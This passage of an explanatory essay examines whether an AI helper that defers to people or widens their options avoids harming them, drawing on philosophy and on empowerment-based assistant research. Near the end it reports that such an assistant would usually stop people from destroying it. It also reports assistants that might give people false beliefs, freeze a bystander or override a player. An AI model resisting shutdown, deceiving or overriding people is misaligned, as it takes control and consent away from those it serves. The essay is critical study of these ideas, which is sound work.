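Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Christiano and Soares were arguing, doubted their shared assumption that a helper who begins with some respect for the preferences of existing weak creatures would keep it after a great deal of reflection. Concepts such as "existing", "weak" and "preferences" may turn out to be confused, much as people who once cared what the sky gods wanted later concluded that there were no such gods. A helper who thought long enough might decide that it was kinder to care equally about all the beings who could exist, including some it would like much better than us.

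Christiano didn't believe that people would give up nearly all their kindness to existing creatures if they had time to think. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher on AI risk, also found this implausible, particularly when the creatures want to go on living. Another participant pointed out that a kind agent could foresee where its reflection was leading and steer away from anything horrifying. Habryka replied that the process might not horrify the agent going through it, even though it would horrify everyone else.

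None of them had direct evidence of what very long reflection does to a mind, so it is hard to know how much weight to give Habryka's doubt. The doubt is about whether a helper would keep deferring, rather than about deference itself. If Ruth's doctor stopped caring what she wanted after reading a great deal of philosophy, he would no longer be deferring to her, so any harm he then did would not show that deference harms people. The doubt still matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on such a helper. It is also a reason against letting the helper improve his own idea of what respecting her means, since a doctor who keeps asking Ruth will at least hear her objections to his new ideas.

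The page on the book's website restates Soares's side of the argument. It lists ways an AI could care slightly about "free people getting what they want" and still produce a terrible future. Only some of these involve deference.

In some scenarios, the AI follows people's wishes too literally. It grants any wish until someone wishes for the end of humanity, or it separates people so that they can ruin only their own lives. Deference in the sense used here would never grant a wish to destroy humanity, because that wish concerns everybody else's life. Separating people prevents them from harming each other, but they could still wreck their own minds, and any claim that respect for autonomy is enough to avoid harm has to account for those cases.

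In other cases, the AI isn't deferring to people. It might hold them to the values of the 2020s for thousands of years after they have outgrown them, or quietly steer their development towards something it prefers. It might give all animals nearly the same weight as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. These are good reasons to worry about what a strange helper would mean by "respect", but they don't show that actually respecting people's wishes is dangerous.

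The same page says that nobody would need to list every human desire and permanently fix its weight. An AI could instead aim at what people are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser. According to the book's website, even this would be very hard to achieve with present methods.

### Ten small steps

The best test of Soares's argument is a case where the recipient agrees to everything. Nora is a 70-year-old widow who likes doing all her own chores. A paid companion moves in. Nora will accept any arrangement within two chores a day of what she currently thinks ideal, so when he offers to do two a day, she agrees. She gets used to this and comes to think it ideal, and the next month she agrees to let him do four. At the beginning, she would have refused to let anyone do more than five.

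The third step takes Nora to six chores, which she would originally have refused. After *n* steps the companion is doing 2*n* chores, so after ten he is doing 20, including choosing her clothes and answering her letters. Nora has agreed to every step, and although she is now 20 units away from her first ideal, her situation exactly matches her present one.

The argument depends on how far her ideal moves. Suppose part of Nora always remembers how she used to live, so that her ideal only ever gets halfway from no chores to the number he is doing. She accepts two chores at first, and her ideal moves to one. She then accepts three, then 3.5, then 3.75, and she never gets as far as four. More generally, if her ideal moves a fraction *f* of the way from where she started, she can never go beyond

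2 / (1 − *f*)

chores. She will eventually pass five only if *f* is more than 3/5. People who keep a firm memory of what they used to want are therefore much safer from this kind of drift, and a helper who wanted to protect Nora could remind her.

Nora's consent also explains less of the outcome than it seems to. If the companion had offered to do two more chores one month and two fewer the next, she would have accepted those offers too, and after ten months she would have been back where she started. She could veto his offers, but he chose which ones to make, so where she ended up was mostly his doing, even though he never acted against her wishes.

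Yet ordinary growth has the same form. Sofia grows up in a strict farming village and at 15 wants only to marry a neighbour and stay there. A teacher lends her some novels, then suggests an exam, then a college in the nearest town. Each step differs only slightly from what she wants at the time. At 35 she is a barrister in the capital and no longer goes to church, a life that would have appalled her at 15. We could use the same numbers for her as for Nora. Few people would say the teacher harmed her, although her parents might.

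Drift alone is therefore not enough to show that a helper has harmed someone. If we blame Nora's companion and praise Sofia's teacher, that may only be because we think independence is better than dependence, which is a view about welfare. But there are other differences to look for. Sofia could go home and farm, while Nora may no longer be able to manage her own money. The companion has an interest in being needed. It also matters whether either of them knew where the steps were leading.

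That last difference suggests a check that doesn't require extrapolation. If the companion can see that Nora will probably depend on him for everything by the end of the year, he can tell her so on the first day. She would reject that outcome, and he would then have to defer to her judgement of the whole path as well as of the next step. If he can't foresee it, he couldn't work out her volition about it either, because he wouldn't know what to ask her wiser self to judge. He could still remind her every few months what she wanted when he arrived, compare that with how she lives now, and offer to hand some chores back.

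This check is incomplete. People often don't expect to get used to new conditions, so Nora may answer that she would never let things go so far. By the time he asks again, she may be sincerely happy to have somebody else dress her, though she once said she would rather die. The as-bad-as-death version of the sufficiency claim gives him no way to decide which Nora to believe, and deference couldn't settle this conflict between earlier and later selves either.

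Extrapolation has the same problem. To learn what Sofia would want if she had "grown up farther", the helper has to imagine her growing up, and she might become a barrister or a nun depending on who lent her books. Each imagined step could seem fine to her, yet together they could lead to someone she would not recognise. Yudkowsky recognises this, and where people's development could go either way, he wants the AI to leave their options open and wait for them to decide. In those cases, a helper who extrapolates would do much the same as one who defers.

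### Boundaries and leaving people alone

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith defends one of the positions between granting wishes and extrapolating volition. (Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants to turn everything into paperclips.) He thinks that being nice involves giving other people's preferences some weight simply because they are theirs. It means treating people with respect and helping them on their own terms when that takes little effort. It doesn't mean adopting all their preferences, since some people are sadists.

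Carlsmith combines this with the liberal idea of boundaries. He imagines a group of law-abiding people who love paperclips and spend all their own money on them. What they keep in their garages is their business, even if a neighbour thinks it is a dreadful waste. Carlsmith calls the wish to control what others do within their own boundaries a "meddling preference". He accepts that some things justify crossing a boundary, such as a parent torturing a child at home, and that it is difficult to work out where the boundaries lie.

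Respect for boundaries explains well why a kind helper wouldn't kill people or run their lives. It prevents many of the gravest harms without anyone having to work out what people would want on reflection. But it is mainly a way to live alongside people with different values, and it leaves some of them living less well than they could. One of Carlsmith's examples is Jim, who sits drunk in front of bad television. He might be much happier with Mozart, but a neighbour who respects his boundaries won't interfere. Nora's case is harder for this view because her companion never crossed a boundary without her permission, which she gave ten times. If boundaries are to protect her, they have to cover how other people shape what she wants, and it is much less clear where those boundaries should be.

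Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the Christiano–Soares exchange, suggests starting from strict non-intervention. As a first approximation, the helper would treat a person and her surroundings as a closed system, give it some resources, and let it run. The helper would ask only afterward which outside influences the system could receive without being corrupted. Nesov thinks the usual talk of preferences leads helpers to look for ways to intervene, when they should look for ways to offer acceptable options without manipulation. Another commenter similarly replied to Soares that if we are worried about ruining the aliens' preferences, we can simply not give them any power or wisdom.

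Leaving people alone would have protected Nora from her companion, but Nesov notes that a closed system can also destroy itself. If Ruth falls in the kitchen again, a helper who has sealed her off from outside influence will leave her on the floor, which is a grave harm compared with what he could have done. Strict non-intervention prevents the changes a helper would cause, but it also gives up most of the help. That makes it a sensible default for someone who doesn't understand the recipient at all and a poor rule for Ruth's doctor, who can ask her whether she wants help getting up.

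### Helping by the recipient's own concepts

Asking works only if the recipient can understand the question. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants by the ants' own concepts, as an analogy for a superintelligent AI that serves us. In the first of a series of short memoirs by these servants, they build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but don't know what to do when a disease kills the colonies. In the second, they have learned to enjoy killing anteaters so much that they breed them on vast farms and release them next to the colonies. The ants can't object to the farms because they can't conceive of a farm.

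Each of the later memoirs describes an attempt to prevent such disasters. In one, the servants may do only what an ant could recognise. They identify a deadly fungus and lead infected ants away, but they may not use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. In another, the ant hill is sacred and nobody may change it. The servants fill other planets with laboratories to protect it, but they can never offer the ants a slightly different hill somewhere safer. In the last, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides what ants would want if they understood physics. It sends some ants away at nearly the speed of light to watch other colonies develop.

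Deference fails badly in the fungus case, because the servants stay within what the ants understand and let them die of something curable. The Council extrapolates what the ants would want, but it doesn't clearly do better. An ant that understood relativity would no longer be much like an ant, so there may be no fact about what it would want. Conitzer suggests that the Council might end up maximising the ants' pleasure minus their pain, and that this would reflect the Council's views about welfare more than anything the ants wanted. Rosati's worry about alien advisers applies here too, with a much wider gap between the adviser and the one advised.

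How much this matters depends on how far the recipient is from understanding the choice. Conitzer considers the possibility that a superintelligent AI would not be so far beyond us, and that we could still usefully weigh in on its decisions with enough time and help. He isn't convinced, and he thinks quantum physics may already be near the limit of what people can grasp. Christiano's argument assumed creatures who could say clearly what they wanted, which is usually a safe assumption when one human being helps another. Ruth doesn't know how an antifungal drug works, but she knows what it is to be ill and to get better, so her doctor can explain what the drug would do for her and ask whether she wants it.

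## Can a helper avoid harm by widening people's options?

A doctor who can't work out what Ruth would want on reflection can still give her more options. He could arrange a stairlift, a bus pass and a trial week in the care home, and let her decide which to use. This increases what she is able to do, whatever she turns out to want, while deferring to her means acting on the wishes she already has.

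Amartya Sen is the best-known defender of widening people's options. In a 1979 lecture, "Equality of What?", he argued that we should judge how well off people are by what they are able to do and be, which he called their capabilities, as well as by their income or satisfaction. A woman who fasts for religious reasons may eat as little as a woman who is starving, but she could eat if she chose to. A wheelchair user may need more money than her neighbour to reach the same shops, so she can have less capability on the same income.

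A helper can consider people's capabilities as well as their contentment. The widows near Calcutta rarely described themselves as ill, but a helper could still ask whether they were able to see a doctor. By this standard, Doris's surgeon has done enough once he offers her a new hip and finds someone to stay with Frank, because she is then able to have the operation. If she declines it, she still has that capability, but she remains in pain.

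The helper still has to decide which capabilities matter. Martha Nussbaum drew up a list of ten, while Sen declined to fix a list. A helper could instead count options. In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved that a few seemingly harmless assumptions about freedom of choice imply that sets of options must be ranked by their number alone. Sen objected that three terrible options give someone less freedom than three excellent ones. That seems right, but a helper can't tell the terrible options from the excellent ones without some view of what people value or what is good for them.

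### When an extra option makes someone worse off

Gerald Dworkin argued in "Is More Choice Better than Less?" (1982) that an extra option can hurt someone. People usually assume it can't, because anyone who doesn't like it can ignore it. Dworkin's simplest reason is that choosing takes time, effort and worry. If Ruth's doctor hands her brochures for thirty care homes, she may spend a miserable month on them and then stay where she is.

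His more interesting reasons concern responsibility and pressure. Once someone can choose, other people can hold her responsible for the result, even if she does nothing. Parents who had no way to test for a disability before birth couldn't be blamed for having a disabled child. Now people may blame parents who turn down a test, and parents who know this may feel pushed into taking it. Similarly, Ruth's falls would be bad luck if there were no care home within fifty miles, but because she could move into one, her daughter can blame her for each fall.

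The philosopher David Velleman made a related argument about assisted dying in 1992. A patient who can ask for death may feel that she owes her exhausted relatives a reason for staying alive, which she wouldn't have to give if she couldn't ask. She might be best off living without the option, worse off living with it, and worst off dead. In that case, offering her the option harms her even if she makes the best choice available.

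Dworkin thought that most choices are valuable for what they lead to, and that being recognised by others as capable of choosing matters in itself. He didn't conclude that people should have few choices. A helper can recognise Ruth as capable of choosing and still ask whether she wants to hear about care homes at all.

### Measuring options in bits

Researchers in computing have a formal version of this goal, which they call empowerment. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. It measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next, using mutual information, which is the amount that knowing her action tells us about the resulting state of the world. If A is her action and S is the result,

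I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

H(S) is our uncertainty about the result before we know what she did, and H(S | A) is what remains once we know. Empowerment is the largest value of I(A; S) over all the ways she might choose her actions.

Suppose four buses leave from Ruth's stop, each for a different place. Once we know which bus she took, we know where she is, so H(S | A) is zero. Our uncertainty beforehand is greatest when she is equally likely to take each bus, so her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the council reroutes the buses so that two go to the library and two to the market, she still has four actions but only two possible results, and her empowerment falls to log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If the drivers picked their destinations at random, her empowerment would be zero.

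Taking the maximum means that Ruth's habits don't count against her. She may go to the library every day, but she could go elsewhere.

The measure also treats all distinct results alike. Ruth gets 2 bits whether she is choosing among four kinds of biscuit or four places to live. This means the measure doesn't need a theory of welfare, but it also leaves it open to Sen's objection about dreadful and splendid options.

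Carol is trying to give up smoking. In the evening she can smoke, knit, walk the dog or ring her sister, which gives her 2 bits of empowerment. She asks her husband to lock her cigarettes away and keep the key, which is a Ulysses contract. If he does, she has three possible results left, or about 1.58 bits (log₂ 3). This would reduce her empowerment by about 0.42 bits, so a helper who wanted to maximise it that evening would have to refuse.

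The result would be the same with any numbers. If someone gains an option and her others stay the same, her empowerment at that moment can't fall, because the maximum is taken over all ways of choosing, including those that ignore the new option. So the measure rules out by definition the possibility that Dworkin raised.

A helper could instead add up Carol's empowerment over all the years he expects her to live. If he predicts that she will smoke, fall ill and become unable to leave the house, locking up the cigarettes gives the higher total. But this calculation leaves out what she wants, so over thirty years he might lock them up even while she protested. Calculating over a single evening has the same problem, since he would then refuse her sincere request to lock them up.

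### Assistants that don't guess the goal

Empowerment appeals to people who build assistants because guessing someone's goal is hard. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants with a reward that included the person's estimated empowerment. In their first test, a simulated person on a grid was trying to reach a goal but couldn't move the heavy blocks around her. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know the goal.

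When four blocks hemmed the person in at the centre, the assistant that maximised her empowerment got her to the goal in all 100 trials. An assistant that inferred her goal also succeeded every time if it had only two candidates and one was right, and it needed fewer steps, 2.6 on average compared with 4.8. But its success rate fell to 50% when it treated every square as a possible goal, and to 55% when the true goal was missing from its two candidates. It failed by putting a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and neither got any further. A real person could have said "not there", so these results favour empowerment mainly over helpers who guess without asking.

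In the second test, 20 people played a video game in which they had to land a spacecraft between two flags, sharing the controls with an automatic copilot. Empowerment takes too long to calculate in such a game, so as a rough substitute Du and colleagues simulated ten random continuations from each position and measured how widely the craft's final positions varied. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with a copilot trained on this measure and 17% of the time with one trained without it. They also found the task easier with the first copilot and felt more in control, but the increase in their sense of control was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions asked.

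When the researchers gave the measure too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft in the air can still go almost anywhere and landing ends that. Ruth's doctor would make the same mistake if, to keep her options open, he never let her give up her place at the care home and settle down.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, wanted a method that would work in more complicated settings. Their assistant maximises "effective empowerment", the mutual information between what the person does now and what happens later, given how she actually behaves. It learns to estimate this by comparing how well it can predict the future with and without knowing her action. On the easiest version of the grid, with two blocks, it did about as well as the 2020 method. With more blocks it did much better than the 2020 method,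 which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. It also beat the 2020 method in a cooking game, scoring 91 in one cramped kitchen, compared with 69 for a random assistant, 39 for one that inferred the person's reward, and 5 for the 2020 method. All the people in these tests were simulated.

Using actual behaviour makes the calculation easier, but the result then depends on Ruth's habits again. If she always takes the library bus, we learn nothing new from her action, so her effective empowerment at the bus stop is zero whether or not the other buses run.

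Myers and colleagues also prove a link between empowerment and getting what one wants. For a person who chooses fairly rationally, and over a long enough period, effective empowerment sets a minimum on the reward she can expect, averaged over all the goals she might have. The proof assumes that these goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, which real people's goals are not. A minimum on the average also guarantees little for someone with one particular goal. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can then go to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that maximised their options might get in the way of the pregnancy. It might also get in the way of Ruth's granddaughter Anna, who wants to be sterilised, because that would permanently close off an option.

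A later system from some of the same researchers leaves more to the person. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming assistant trained to write only what the programmer would predictably have written next, and to stop where a real decision begins. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred it to an assistant without this training. It made fewer suggestions, but people accepted a larger share of them (8.1% versus 6.2%) and deleted less of what they had accepted. If it worked for letters too, it might have helped Martin write to his estranged brother by filling in the address and leaving him to decide what to say. But the researchers tested it only on programming puzzles, and a predictable decision can still matter to the person making it. Ruth, for example, would be furious if nobody asked her about the care home, even though everyone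 knows she will say no.

### Options taken from someone else

Most of these experiments involve only an assistant and the person it helps. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander. On a five-by-five grid, a user and a bystander each try to reach their own goals while an assistant moves boxes to help the user. Some assistants were trained to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal, but none took the bystander into account. The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if her actions had less influence on what happened next than with an assistant that acted at random.

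They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability. The bystander was disempowered in these proportions of them:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two approaches differed significantly only in the last two rows. Assistants that inferred the user's goal learned to freeze the bystander whenever she moved near the user. Those that maximised empowerment had less reason to, because their calculations were already based on the assumption that she moved at random. The low 27% may therefore depend more on that assumption than on any advantage of empowerment as a goal.

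Bystanders lost options in other ways too. In one layout, an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and both kinds of assistant left her there because freeing her did nothing for the user. This counts as disempowerment only in comparison with a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box. She had no fewer options than if the assistant had done nothing.

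Yang and colleagues also tested an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one left her with more empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals.

The claim that respect for autonomy is enough to avoid harm covers only the people being helped, so harm to a bystander doesn't refute it. But many helpers serve several people, and giving one of them more options can leave another with fewer. If a care home has one minibus and the manager lets Ruth use it every morning, George can't get to his morning hospital appointments.

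### Counting the goals people can reach

In August 2026 a more elaborate proposal tried to deal with several of these problems together. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure a person's power by the goals she could attain. A goal here is any set of states of the world that she might want. For each possible goal, the AI system estimates the probability p that she would attain it if she tried, with a reduction for delay. It takes account of her mistakes and of how other people are likely to behave, but it doesn't guess which goal she has. Her power in bits is then

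log₂ (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²).

If Ruth is certain to attain whichever of two goals she chooses, the sum is 2 and she has 1 bit. If she has a 50% chance of attaining whichever of four goals she chooses, the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and she has 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities, as Heitzig and Potham suggest, gives more weight to goals she can attain reliably.

This measure can fall when someone gains an option. Suppose Ruth is choosing a care home from a list, each home would suit a different goal, and she is more likely to pick the wrong one as the list gets longer. For a person with a moderate tendency to make mistakes, their model gives these results, ignoring delay:

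| Homes on the list | Chance she picks the one she wants | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 |

An assistant that maximised her power would show her about six homes. Showing her twenty would leave her with hardly more power than showing her two. This addresses part of Dworkin's first worry, since long lists cause mistakes, but it doesn't account for the miserable month with the brochures or the pressure from her daughter.

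The proposal combines different people's power in a way that gives more weight to those who have least. If everyone can attain their goals for certain, and we use the setting from the same researchers' earlier paper, we divide 1 by each person's number of options and add up the results. A lower total is better. If Ruth and George have two options each, the total is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If Ruth loses one, she alone contributes 1, so the total rises however many options George gains, and his gains can't make up for her loss.

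The protection weakens as more people benefit. If Doris also has two options, the total starts at 1.5. Leaving Ruth with one option and giving George and Doris eight each lowers it to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25, which is an improvement under the rule. With a stronger setting, more people must benefit before the rule allows Ruth to lose her choice, but a large enough number is still sufficient.

Heitzig and Potham work out how an assistant with this objective would behave in simple cases. It would ask people to confirm an order before obeying it, because they make mistakes. It would usually let people pause it, but in most cases it would stop them from destroying it, because they would permanently lose the options it gives them. This conflicts with the argument from correction, which relied on Ruth's power to stop any help she didn't want. A carer might be right that Ruth could do less without him,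 but if he refused to be dismissed for that reason, she could no longer stop his help.

They also expect, without a formal analysis, that the helper would give someone the means to harm herself only if it thought she most probably wouldn't do so. It might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them attain their goals.

Nobody has yet shown that an assistant would behave in these ways outside very small environments. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical and leaves testing to a companion paper. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) tested an earlier version on a small grid, where a simulated person stood behind a locked door. In all five training runs, a robot that didn't know her goal learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. The grid had only one person on it, so the test couldn't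 show whether the rule for sharing power between people works.

### Which harms does this prevent?

Widening people's options protects them best when the harm would come from a helper's wrong guess about what they want, or from being trapped. If Ruth's doctor wrongly thinks that safety matters most to her, a stairlift and a trial week in the care home do less damage than a permanent move, because she can still go home. Many outcomes that people consider as bad as death are also less bad when people can get out of them. For example, someone who dreads life in an institution has much less to fear from one that she can leave.

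This approach is weaker against harms that leave a person's options intact. A new painkiller that left Ruth just as mobile would add nothing to her power, however much better she felt. Sharma and colleagues found that some chatbot users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories, but those users could still do nearly everything they could do before. Nora, whose companion gradually took over all her chores, might even rate as having a lot of power, because she can have almost anything done by asking him. Heitzig and Potham suggest making an assistant assume that it may one day break down, so that it has a reason to keep people able to manage without it. With that assumption, Nora's companion would have left her some of the cooking.

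Other people choose badly from a good set of options, as Tim did when he turned down surgery for his cancer. A helper who only offers options can do nothing more for him. A helper who maximises Tim's power over his lifetime has a strong reason to operate without his consent, because he will have no options if he dies. That might save Tim, but the same reasoning would lead the helper to override the patient who refuses a blood transfusion for religious reasons, and to replace Doris's hip while she objected.
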